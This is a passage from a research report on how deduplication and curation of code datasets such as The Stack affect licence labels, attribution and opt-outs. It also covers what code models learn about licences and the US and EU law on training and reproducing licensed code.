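Deduplication then keeps only one of these two copies, which determines the repository listed in the corpus. Under v3's rule, this is the popular application, which a reader could easily mistake for the file's source. Even if a popular MIT project copies a file from an obscure MIT project, so that the surviving record has the right licence label, it credits the wrong people.

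Deduplication also removes evidence that a licence label is wrong. Before deduplication, the corpus contained two nearly identical files, one labelled MIT and the other with no licence. At least one of those labels probably misstates the author's terms, and a reviewer who saw both could investigate. After deduplication, the training subset has only one of the labels. The full v3 corpus keeps both copies with the same cluster number, so a reviewer could still find the conflict there, but not the original's GPL label, which is missing from both releases.

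The surviving file may still contain a licence notice. Suppose the library's copy of the parser starts with a GPL notice that the application's developers deleted from theirs. The copies would still fall into one cluster, and v3 would keep the application's copy, which lacks the notice. If the developers had left the notice in, it would survive deduplication, but the metadata would still list the file as "no licence" because the licence scan doesn't cover the headers of ordinary source files.

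Automated licence detection can make mistakes even when no code has been copied. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of research on code models, notes that the tools exclude some code that meets licensing rules and let through some that doesn't. It also describes removing identical or near-identical code held under different licences as an open research problem. For v2, GitHub's event records gave no repository-level licence for 96.93% of repositories, so Lozhkov and colleagues had to use automated tools to scan those repositories' files for licence texts.

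### Removal requests and other people's copies

Developers can ask for their code to be removed from The Stack, which is called opting out. According to BigCode's *Datasets* page, they list the repositories they want to exclude, and BigCode checks that they own them. They can also ask for the removal of particular commits and GitHub issues, which are discussions about a project. The page offers no way to request the removal of copies in other people's repositories. Hugging Face also handles opt-outs for v3 by repository.

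Before training StarCoder2, the models built on v2, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations that had opted out. Lozhkov and colleagues report that this removed 22,066 files from the source code data, or about 14 per repository. In a deduplicated dataset, removing a repository deletes only the files whose surviving copy came from that repository. If a more popular project had copied one of the owner's files, near-duplicate removal could already have dropped the owner's version and kept the project's copy, which would remain in the dataset after the opt-out.

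Deduplication can also make an opt-out more effective. Suppose the library's copy of the parser survives near-duplicate removal, and the library's owner then opts out. If the developers delete the library from the finished dataset, no copy of the parser remains, because they have already discarded the others. If they delete the library before near-duplicate removal, the application's copy survives instead. Hugging Face says it removes opted-out repositories from v3 before each patch release, but doesn't say whether it then chooses new survivors for the affected clusters.

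An owner who checks whether their repositories are in the dataset will not learn about copies elsewhere. Someone who contributes to a project owned by an organisation may also be unable to opt out themselves. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the NixOS Discourse forum, a contributor to the NixOS software project objected to the inclusion of their work. The repositories belonged to the organisation, so the contributor had to ask someone with enough authority to opt out.

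Removing code from one version of a dataset also doesn't remove it from earlier versions. A developer posting as arborelia, in *Legal issue(s)*, complained that Hugging Face was still distributing their code in v2.0.1 after removing it from v2.1, and that StarCoder2 had been trained on the earlier version. This problem would exist even if nobody had copied the code.

### How often The Stack v2 names a later copy

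In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how often cases like this example occur in The Stack v2. They looked up each file's Git hash in World of Code and, if several projects contained the file, treated the one with the earliest commit as its origin. They then compared this origin with the repository recorded in The Stack and, if the two differed, compared their licences.

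They examined two lists of files from v2, which they called "full" and "smol". BigCode made the smol list, a training set, by removing near-duplicates, selecting 17 programming languages, and applying other filters. The table uses the counts from the study's tables, which differ in one place from its written summary.

| Measurement | Full set | Small deduplicated set |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
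| Files that appear in several projects | 90.3 million | 9.8 million |
| Share of these with a different origin | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| Files with a different origin and a different licence status | 22.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Files whose different origin has a restrictive licence | 2.89 million | 0.29 million |
| Restrictive-origin files as a share of all files | 0.50% | 0.33% |

For about two-thirds of the reused files in the full set, The Stack names a project other than the earliest one known. Choosing a project at random can produce an error rate this high. If a file appears in two projects, a random choice names the later one half of the time, and with three projects it is wrong two-thirds of the time. Any dataset that records a single repository per file will often name a copy unless its developers look for the origin.

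A wrong origin doesn't always mean a wrong licence status. In the full set, 63% of the files with a different origin had the same status in both repositories. Both repositories had permissive licences for 11.8 million files, and neither had a licence for 26.6 million. Even when both licences are permissive, the origin can matter for attribution, because the two projects may have different copyright holders.

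The remaining 22.5 million files had conflicting licence information:

| Status in The Stack | Status at the origin | Files in the full set | Files in the small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | No licence | 10.26 million | 0.72 million |
| No licence | Permissive | 9.31 million | 0.66 million |
| No licence | Restrictive | 1.87 million | 0.19 million |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.02 million | 0.09 million |

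In the second row, the code looks less free to use in the dataset than it was at its origin. A developer who discards all unlicensed files would lose these 9.3 million unnecessarily. The last two rows are the most serious, since a project with restrictive terms seems to be the source of a file that The Stack labels permissive or unlicensed. About 65% of these files in the full set are labelled "no licence", like the parser in the v3 example. Keeping only files labelled permissive would remove that 65% but leave the 1.02 million in the last row.

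The counts are estimates of mismatches between projects, not of licence violations. A file's earliest commit in World of Code isn't always where it was first published, because its author may have published it outside public version control and because Git lets users set a commit's date. Jahanshahi and Mockus assigned each file the licence of its project, although a file can have different terms from its project. They also looked only for exact copies, so they could not trace a file to its origin if the person who copied it had changed even one character. The true number of files with restrictive origins could be higher or lower than 2.89 million.

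### Is the deduplicated set worse?

Jahanshahi and Mockus report that 12.9% of the licence conflicts in the full set involve a restrictive origin, compared with 17.2% in the small set. This increase doesn't show that deduplication makes the problem worse, because conflicts are less common in the small set. Files with restrictive origins fall from 0.50% to 0.33% of all files, a drop of about a third.

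The other measures are also evidence against harm. After deduplication, the share of reused files attributed to the wrong origin fell from 67.4% to 61.8%. It would probably have risen if near-duplicate removal regularly replaced originals with copies. The share of all files with any licence conflict also fell, from 3.9% to 1.9%.

These figures weaken the claim that deduplication makes licence information worse, but they don't show that it helps. The small set should have been a subset of the full one, yet Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the two lists overlapped by only 26%. The small set also covers far fewer languages, and copying varies greatly between languages. Its other filters delete automatically generated files and data files, which people may copy more or less often than ordinary code.

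The full set may itself have been deduplicated. The Stack v2 has more than three billion files, but the full list has only 583 million. That is close to the size of the largest StarCoder2 model's training data, in which Lozhkov and colleagues report 528 million files in 32 popular languages alone. BigCode had already removed near-duplicates from that data. If the full list came from it, the study compared two deduplicated sets, and the differences between them come from something else, such as the choice of languages.

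In a fair test, researchers would trace the origins of one set of files, then remove near-duplicates without changing anything else. They could compare the share of files attributed to the wrong origin before and after, and repeat the test with different rules for choosing which copy to keep. A rule based on stars could keep the original more often than random selection if originals tend to be more popular than their copies.

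### Copyleft code in six open datasets

Researchers can also look for hidden licence problems by collecting copyleft code and searching for it in training datasets. Popescu's (2025) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, describes a study that did this. The study used six surveys of language models to identify 53 models trained on whole code files. Many of their datasets were private or impossible to reconstruct, so the study examined six open ones, which contained 514 million files in total.

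The study collected about 35 million files in 32 languages from repositories under the GPL or AGPL, two strong copyleft licences. It used hashes to find exact copies of these files in the six datasets. It also searched the comment at the start of each file for mentions of either licence. Of the six datasets, only The Stack and RedPajama were presented as containing just permissively licensed code.

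| Dataset | Files | Exact copies of copyleft files | Opening comment mentions GPL or AGPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The study found 38 million exact copies, including 16.1 million in The Stack, counting a file once for each dataset that contains it. Checking repository licences seems to have kept out most files with a GPL notice at the top, but not files that also appear in copyleft projects. The Stack has a larger share of exact copies than GitHub-Code, whose developers didn't filter by licence.

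Only 2.07 million files in The Stack mention the GPL or AGPL in their opening comment, so at least 14 million (87%) of its 16.1 million exact copies do not. The study counts these files as copies of copyleft code because they also appear in a repository with a copyleft licence, but they may have originated elsewhere. For example, a GPL project can legally include an MIT file if it keeps the required notice, and the study would then count the MIT original in The Stack as an exact copy of copyleft code. Popescu's figures show how much the datasets overlap with copyleft projects, but not where the shared files originated.

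The large overlap between Popescu's copyleft repositories and The Pile may partly reflect how both datasets were collected. Popescu collected repositories in descending order of stars, and The Pile's developers also used a star filter, so both datasets favour popular projects.

Popescu also searched for edited copies, using 7.8 million files from Java repositories under the GPL or AGPL. Removing generated files and duplicates within this collection left about 3.03 million. About 900,000 of these had an exact copy in the Java part of The Stack v2, and another 800,000 had a near-duplicate there. Together they made up 56% of the distinct copyleft files. The search for near-duplicates compared runs of seven characters and accepted more false matches in order to find more real ones, so some near-duplicates may be separately written files with similar standard Java code.

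*The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to the parser example. It presents a dataset of copyleft code for testing models, with a mark on each file that also appeared in a major training dataset. Comments and spaces were removed before files were compared, so deleting a licence notice would not hide a copy. One file, from the GPL-2.0 repository `whily/yalo` (571 stars), has an exact match in The Stack v2 but not in v1.

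Someone may have copied this file into a project with no licence or a permissive one. Or BigCode's software may have missed the GPL licence in the original repository and included the file directly. A match alone doesn't show which happened, and better licence detection would fix only the second problem.

### Separating deduplication from earlier errors

The 16.1 million matching files were in The Stack because they appeared in repositories that BigCode's process had classified as permissive. Near-duplicate removal was not the cause, since Popescu used the version from which BigCode had removed only exact duplicates. The application's copy of the parser would be in the corpus for the same reason, with or without deduplication.

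Wrong licence labels are common in other kinds of data too. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, usually without owning the rights. To avoid it, they left out sources when they weren't confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They still warn that finding every case is very hard.

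Labels also change when developers build one product from another. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In chains where every step had a known type of licence, permissive terms lasted from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time, compared with less than 7% for every type with stronger conditions. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and stated a known type of licence, 314 did not keep the model's licence type. The study covers whole datasets and models, so it doesn't measure errors in individual files, but it shows that labels can disappear without deduplication.

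Near-duplicate removal reduces the number of mislabelled copies, so a model trains on the parser once instead of twice. But it also removes the second label, which might have led someone to question the first. Whether the share of mislabelled files rises or falls depends on which copy the keep rule tends to choose, and none of these studies measured that.

Later datasets can inherit the licence label that remains after deduplication. The Common Pile relied on BigCode's licence labels for The Stack v2 when it included source code. If a copied GPL file was labelled MIT there, it could enter the Common Pile as openly licensed code, even though the Common Pile's developers applied stricter checks to other sources.

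## What do models learn about licences, and does curation change it?

Developers usually leave the licence labels in a dataset's metadata out of the training text, so the labels have no direct effect on a model. Models learn about licences from notices at the top of source files, licence files and documentation. In a 2024 test, several models could usually name the licence of permissive code they had copied, but almost none could do so for copyleft code. Nobody seems to have tested whether deduplication or star filtering changes this.

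### Four kinds of knowledge

A model trained on the GPL date parser from the previous section could learn four different things:

- the wording of the GPL
- that this parser is under the GPL
- the habit of starting a new file with a licence notice
- that the parser comes from a particular project

A model can learn to add licence notices, to reproduce licence texts, or to associate code with its licence and origin, and it can learn any of these without the others. A model that puts an MIT notice with an invented name on every file has learned to add notices but has not learned where its code came from. Another might reproduce the whole GPL without associating it with a parser released under it. A programmer who receives a copied passage needs to know its licence and origin, and an invented notice is worse than no notice.

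### Which licence goes with which code

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could name the licence of code they reproduced. To distinguish copying from coincidence, it used the legal idea of "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation.

To turn this idea into a measurable standard, they used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 from code it had not seen, then compared its completions with the originals. Similar text alone was not proof of copying, since the model sometimes reproduced a simple unseen function exactly. The team settled on four conditions:

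- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count that rises with each branch or loop, is above 3.
- The two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures.
- They share at least one identical comment.

Twenty-four completions met all four conditions, all for functions from the training data. In a second round with new functions and two models, 33 completions qualified, again all for functions from the training data. Five programmers and three lawyers then judged these pairs without knowing their origin, and on average ruled out independent creation for 32 of the 33. The standard therefore produces few false positives, but it misses a lot of copying, including any copied function without comments.

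The benchmark has 4,187 Python functions from widely copied files that have a licence notice at the top. The median function's file appeared in 54 projects. Whenever a model's completion was strikingly similar to the original, the team asked the model for the licence. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Strikingly similar completions | Correct licence, permissive code | Correct licence, copyleft code |
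|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases |
| StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | No cases |

Xu and colleagues emphasise a range of 0.88% to 2.01%, but this covers only the three models that were best at programming. Across all 14 models, the share ran from zero to 2.17%. The finding that models fail on copyleft code is based on only 25 completions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the licence correctly for two of them, and the other models for none.

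The high scores on permissive code may not reflect much knowledge either. About 84% of the benchmark's permissive functions are under Apache-2.0, so a model that always answered "Apache-2.0" would score about 84% on permissive code and zero on copyleft code. GPT-4o scored almost exactly that. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out answers that acknowledge copyleft sources, but guessing the most common licence would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 failed completely, so not every model guessed this way.

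It is also unclear how much the models had to remember. Xu and colleagues list the file's header comments among the parts of the prompt and don't mention removing the licence from them. Some prompts were only two lines long, too short to hold a licence notice as well as the function's first line and description. If other prompts included the licence, a model could have taken the answer from there instead of recalling it.

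Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the strikingly similar completions. Relative to their numbers, the models reproduced them about one-sixth as often as permissive functions. Developers may have kept copyleft files out of the training data, or the copyleft files may have had fewer copies. StarCoder2 had no copyleft cases, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its file-level licence checks. This is weak evidence that the checks worked, because two other models also had none despite producing a larger number of strikingly similar completions.

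All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and no comparable test of 2025 or 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the percentages are best read as describing older models. The test also doesn't measure how often models write licence notices unprompted, because the team asked for the licence.

### Can assistants say where their code came from?

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on Java methods from 146 popular repositories, nearly all under copyleft licences. They asked the model for each method five times and used a plagiarism detector to measure how similar each answer was to the original. At least one answer scored above 0.7 for 3.35% of methods when the model had only the method's first line and description, and for 19.5% when it also had the rest of the surrounding class.

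For the methods with the closest matches, the team then instructed the model to "not copy any known implementation". They concluded that GPT-4 showed no awareness of reproducing licensed code. However, a match with a copyleft file doesn't prove that the model learned the code from that file. One of their examples solves a popular programming exercise for which many people have published solutions. The surrounding class also makes a method easier to predict, whether or not the model has memorised it.

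Some assistants provide links with their code. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) found that 66% of 1,006 links from Bing Copilot and 28% of 514 links from Google Gemini were relevant. A page relevant to a programming task is not necessarily the source of the generated code. When the researchers asked Gemini for more information about its code, it often gave links, but when they asked for its sources, its response was often that it had written the code itself.

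Both assistants probably find these links by searching the web after writing the code, so the links are poor evidence of what the models learned in training. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a tool explicitly designed to work this way. It searches the web for code that resembles a model's output, keeps the close matches and looks up their licences. It doesn't need the training data, so it works with closed models. But a search for matching text can just as easily find a later copy with the wrong licence as the original.

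### What each curation step could change

Curation can affect each of the four kinds of knowledge differently. The table lists effects predicted from how each curation step works, not measured effects.

| Step | Licence wording | Licence of particular code | Habit of writing notices | Origin of particular code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | Almost unchanged | Fewer repetitions to learn from | Could rise or fall | One project's name instead of many |
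| Keeping a relabelled copy | Unchanged | Wrong or missing | Almost unchanged | Later project's name |
| Removing copyright notices | Learned from other documents | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Authors' names lost |
| Adding repository names | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Name linked to code |

Near-duplicate removal barely affects what models learn about licence wording, because thousands of different files still carry the same notice. It could have more effect on what they learn about which licence applies to particular code. Suppose that 300 of the parser's 400 copies have the correct GPL notice, 80 have no notice and 20 have an incorrect MIT notice. Without deduplication, the GPL notice appears with the parser 15 times as often as the MIT notice. If deduplication keeps only one copy, chosen at random, there is a 75% chance that it has the GPL notice, a 20% chance that it has no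 notice and a 5% chance that it has the MIT notice.

How deduplication affects a model's tendency to write licence notices depends on which files people copy. If a corpus has 1,000 unique files without notices and 100 copies each of ten library files with notices, half of its files have a notice. After deduplication, only ten files in 1,010 do, about 1%. If people mostly copied files without notices, deduplication would raise the share instead. Star filtering could also raise it if popular projects add notices more often than others.

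Some developers remove copyright notices from training data. *OpenCoder* reports that more than 15% of code files began with one. Its developers deleted these notices from the opening comments because they considered them repetitive, irrelevant to programming and possibly harmful to performance. They also replaced personal information, such as email addresses, with placeholders. They tested deduplication, star filtering and other choices, but reported no experiment on removing notices, so the expected benefit is unconfirmed.

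OpenCoder's pipeline removed near-duplicates before it removed notices, so it could leave identical copies of a program in the training data. Its near-duplicate search split 2,048 MinHash values into 16 bands of 128. By the formula given earlier, it would find a pair with a similarity of 0.95 only about 2% of the time. If two files contain the same 1,000-shingle program under different notices of 25 shingles each, their similarity is 1,000/1,050, or 0.95, so both would probably survive. Removing the notices would then make the files identical, and the model would train on the same program twice.

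*Steel-LLM* (2025), a report on a Chinese-centred language model, lists a similar step from a ready-made data-processing toolkit. The step removes an opening notice only if it contains the word "copyright", so it would delete a full notice with the author's name but keep a comment such as `# License: GPL`. Another step in the same pipeline deletes web links, including any that point to a licence's full text. Other developers who use the toolkit can remove notices without writing their own rules.

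StarCoder's developers sometimes placed a repository's name and star count before its code in the training text, which gives the model a chance to link code with a project. But in The Stack v2, about two-thirds of the reused files that Jahanshahi and Mockus traced came from an earlier source than the repository listed for them, so the same method would often teach the model to link reused code with a project that had copied it.

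### Why a label at the top is hard to recall

Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. When a licence notice comes first, the model learns which code tends to follow that notice. It is trained much less to identify the licence from the code, which is what a programmer needs. Experiments with source labels on ordinary text suggest that this order matters.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 documents about fictitious people. Each document had an identifier. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

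Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of a document, gave poor results. The team suggests that the model linked the identifier with the whole document rather than with individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model correctly answered a question about the held-out documents, its first choice of identifier was right 47% of the time. But the repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

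Xu and colleagues suggested moving licence information to the end of code files. These results imply that this would not be enough, because the model would also need training in how to use the information.

In the experiment, the model learned to cite documents only when it trained on several versions of each, with the sentences reordered but the identifier unchanged. Repeating a fact in other documents, with other identifiers, improved the answers but not the citations. Copies of a source file that keep the same licence notice resemble the reordered versions, while copies under different repository names resemble the repeated facts. Removing near-duplicates might therefore weaken a model's knowledge of a file's licence more than its knowledge of the file's project. This is only an analogy, since simple sentences about invented people are very different from source code.

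In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and to models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used document titles as identifiers and measured citation precision, the share of a model's citations that were correct. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Precision on scientific papers | Precision on newly written documents |
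|---|---|---|
| No further training on the documents | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end of each passage | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Practice questions linking titles and facts | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on the fictitious biographies, made almost no difference here. Explicit training in both directions, from a title to the document's facts and from facts to the title, did work. This training material was about seven times as long as the original documents. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers but cited none of the right papers. The test was harder for GPT-4.1 because the team could not limit its citations to a list of real titles.

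Repeated training on the same text helped the model recognise documents but not cite them. In a separate test on the newly written documents, more repetition increased the share of titles the model could name when shown the full document from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy in citing a source for its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. If code behaves the same way, leaving exact copies in the corpus could help a model recognise the licence of a complete file but do little for a programmer who asks about a rewritten function.

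### Source labels that speed up training

Other researchers add source labels to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a web page's address before its text for the first 90% of training and omitting it for the last 10%, so that the finished model works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens, with the addresses included, matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training.

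Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that labels placed before the text had to be detailed to speed up training. A precise quality score helped about as much as the URL, but a score rounded to one of three levels did not help. A licence label with only two values, like the one in The Stack v3, would therefore probably not speed up training if placed before the code. Coarse quality scores did help a little when placed after the text.

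These methods haven't been shown to teach a model to name its sources. When Fan and colleagues put the web address before the text, they excluded it from the training objective, so the model learned to use addresses but not to produce them. When they put it after the text, the model learned to predict the address, but the average score on nine tests barely changed, from 46.7 to 46.8. They did not test whether this model could cite a source for its answers.

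A model can contain information about a source that never appears in its output. In the same study, a small classifier reading a model's later layers identified with 100% accuracy which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. A code model might likewise represent a project's style without being able to name the project.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have tested what the matched models from the deduplication and star-filtering experiments, or any similar models, learned about licences, so the effect of curation on this learning is unmeasured.

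Researchers could start on this question without training any new models, because Ben Allal and colleagues released all of theirs. A copy of the model card, *Text Generation*, lists separate versions trained on the base data, on starred repositories and on data with stricter near-duplicate removal. The final SantaCoder model trained for twice as long as the others, so it is not a fair comparison.

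These models are a limited test. Their developers tried to include only permissively licensed code, so they are of little use for studying copyleft. Even the base data had already had near-duplicates removed once. The models are also small. If one reproduced 1% of LiCoEval's functions, which would be a lot for its size, there would be only about 42 answers to grade, and an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

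A better measure would use the model's probabilities, which give a result for every function. Let P(ℓ | c) be the probability that the model names licence ℓ after seeing code c, and let c′ be unrelated code in the same programming language. The association between the code and the licence is then

$$A(\ell,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(\ell \mid c)}{P(\ell \mid c')}$$

Suppose a model gives Apache-2.0 a probability of 60% after unrelated code and 66% after a file that is under Apache-2.0. The score is 0.14. If it gives the GPL 5% after unrelated code and 20% after the date parser, the score is 2. If researchers graded only the most likely answer, they would probably mark the model right on the Apache file and wrong on the parser, although it has learned much more about the parser. In practice, they would average the probability after unrelated code over many files.

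### An experiment that could answer the question

A full test would train several models of the same design, for the same number of tokens, on differently curated versions of one corpus.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Only exact duplicates removed | Baseline |
| Random clusters from the baseline, with all their copies | Effect of having less data |
| One random copy per cluster | Effect of near-duplicate removal |
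| Most-starred copy per cluster | Effect of a keep rule like v3's |
| Earliest known copy per cluster | Effect of keeping the original |
| Most-starred copy, without notices | Effect of removing notices |
| Only repositories with at least five stars | Effect of star filtering |
| Random repositories, same size as the starred set | Size control for star filtering |

The random clusters should add up to the same size as the deduplicated data, so that the models make the same number of passes over each. Each version would need several runs.

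Researchers could measure each of the four kinds of knowledge separately. To test knowledge of licence text, they could prompt the models with the first lines of common licences and check the continuations for licence wording. The association score would measure knowledge of each file's licence. To measure the habit of writing notices, researchers could ask the models for new files, count how many begin with a notice, and record any invented names. To test knowledge of origin, they could give the models a passage and compare the probabilities of the names of the original project, the project containing the surviving copy, and several unrelated projects.

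The frequency of notices is a second confound. In the earlier example, deduplication cut the share of files with a notice from 50% to 1%. A model trained on the smaller corpus would write fewer notices just because it had seen fewer. To control for this, another version of the deduplicated data could repeat files with notices until their share of the training text matched the baseline. If a model trained on that version resumed writing notices but its association scores stayed low, deduplication would have weakened the model's knowledge of particular files as well as making notices rarer.

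The true origins of real files are often uncertain, so researchers could also add invented functions with invented project names. Some would appear once and others 10 or 100 times, with small edits. In some clusters, half of the copies would have a different licence notice. Since the researchers would know the right answer for every function, they could measure how the number of copies and the share of wrong notices affect what a model learns. They could also include copyleft notices, which would otherwise be rare in a corpus like The Stack v3.

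Comparing the version that keeps the most-starred copy of each file with the one that keeps the earliest would give the clearest test of the keep rule, because the two would differ only in which copies they contain.

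## Does lost licence information matter in law?

Losing the record of a file's licence does not change the licence. Anyone who distributes the file, or copies a protected part of it into a product, has the same duties to the copyright holder as before, but is less likely to know about them. Training a model on the file may not need a licence, though courts have only partly settled this. A ruling that training is lawful does not make the model's output lawful.

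### What each licence requires

Permissive licences require people to keep the notices with the code, and Apache-2.0 also requires them to mark the files they change. Judge Eric Miller calls attribution one of the most common conditions of open-source licences in the US appeals court ruling *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Anyone who distributes a derivative of GPL code must also provide the derivative's source code. If a file has no licence, GitHub's terms let other users view it and fork its repository on the site, but give no general permission to use the code elsewhere.

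To comply, a programmer needs to know the copyright holder's name for attribution, the correct licence for copyleft, and whom to ask for permission to use an unlicensed file. For the GPL date parser in the earlier example, The Stack v3 would list a popular application as the source and label the file "no licence". A programmer who relied on this record would ask the wrong people for permission. Under US law, they could still be liable for infringement even if they acted in good faith, although a court may then award lower damages.

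Copyright protects the way code is written but not the method it carries out, so similar code does not always infringe. A model that reproduces only a function's logic may copy nothing protected, and a function as simple as `mean` may have too little original expression to protect. The table covers output that does copy a protected part.

| Licence of the file | Training, if an exception applies | Training, if none applies | Distributing the copied output |
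|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | No licence needed | Allowed on the licence's conditions | Allowed with the notices |
| Copyleft | No licence needed | Disputed whether the model must carry the same terms | Allowed with the notices, and derivative works under the same licence |
| None | No licence needed | Not allowed without permission | Not allowed without permission or a separate exception |

Missing licence records also affect software built on models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to the models they used and the datasets behind those models. Of these repositories, models and datasets, 35.4% had no declared licence, and 52% of the chains linking them contained at least one licence conflict. The 52% figure probably overstates the legal problem, because the team counted some combinations of MIT and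 Apache-2.0 as conflicts, and programmers routinely combine the two. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 60 conflicts the team reported to them.

### Can developers train without a licence?

Al-Kaswan and Izadi argue that a code model can be seen as a derivative of its training data. On this view, a developer who trains on GPL code must release the model under the GPL, and one who mixes code under incompatible licences cannot comply with all of them. OpenAI and others argue that training is fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. If training on a file is fair use, the file's licence does not restrict the training.

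Two California judges accepted the fair use defence for language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but noted that the authors had not claimed that the model gave users infringing copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

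The first US appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled the other way, on different facts. In September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had built a search tool using material derived from its rival Westlaw's legal summaries, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon. No US appeals court seems to have decided whether training a code model is fair use.

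In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers want the court to rule that Anthropic infringed the copyright in 499 song lyrics by training on them and through the output of its model Claude. Anthropic argues that the court must judge training separately from output, that lyrics were a tiny part of the public web text it used, and that users are responsible for any lyrics the model produces. The court had decided none of these questions by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In a brief filed that month in the litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group of rights holders, described generative AI as "stealing" creative works.

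Al-Kaswan and Izadi point out that even if fair use covers training, it may not cover word-for-word output. If a model reproduces a parser and a programmer ships it in a closed-source product, the programmer is using it for the same purpose as its author. That is harder to defend as a new kind of use than extracting patterns from millions of files.

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works, including computer programs, for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text and other data), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. A file without a licence may therefore be open to mining, since its author may never have reserved that right. Whether a GPL notice counts as a reservation is unsettled. The exception covers the copies made for the analysis, but does not let anyone distribute a mined file or a model's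 copy of it.

### The rule against removing copyright notices

Section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act protects copyright management information, which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and the terms of a licence. It prohibits three things:

- intentionally removing or altering this information
- distributing the information itself, knowing that someone has altered or removed it without permission
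- distributing copies of works, knowing that someone has removed or altered their information without permission

The person must also know, or in a civil case have reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement. Section 1202 is useful to open-source programmers because courts have generally not required them to register their work before suing under it. An American author must register a work before suing for ordinary infringement, and few programmers do. Section 1202 also provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

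### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding assistants Copilot and Codex. They alleged that the tools reproduced their code without the names, notices and licence terms that came with it.

Judge Jon Tigar at first let the section 1202(b) claims proceed, but he later ruled that they required an identical copy, as Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains. This was a serious problem for the programmers because their own complaint said that Copilot's output was more often a modification than a verbatim copy. These modifications included near-identical copies with trivial changes, according to the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the claims again because the programmers had not identified any identical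 copies.

On appeal, the programmers argued that the law does not require identical copies (Mealey's, *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case*, 2025). They also argued that, even if it did, the companies' conduct would meet the requirement because they had trained on exact copies after removing the copyright information.

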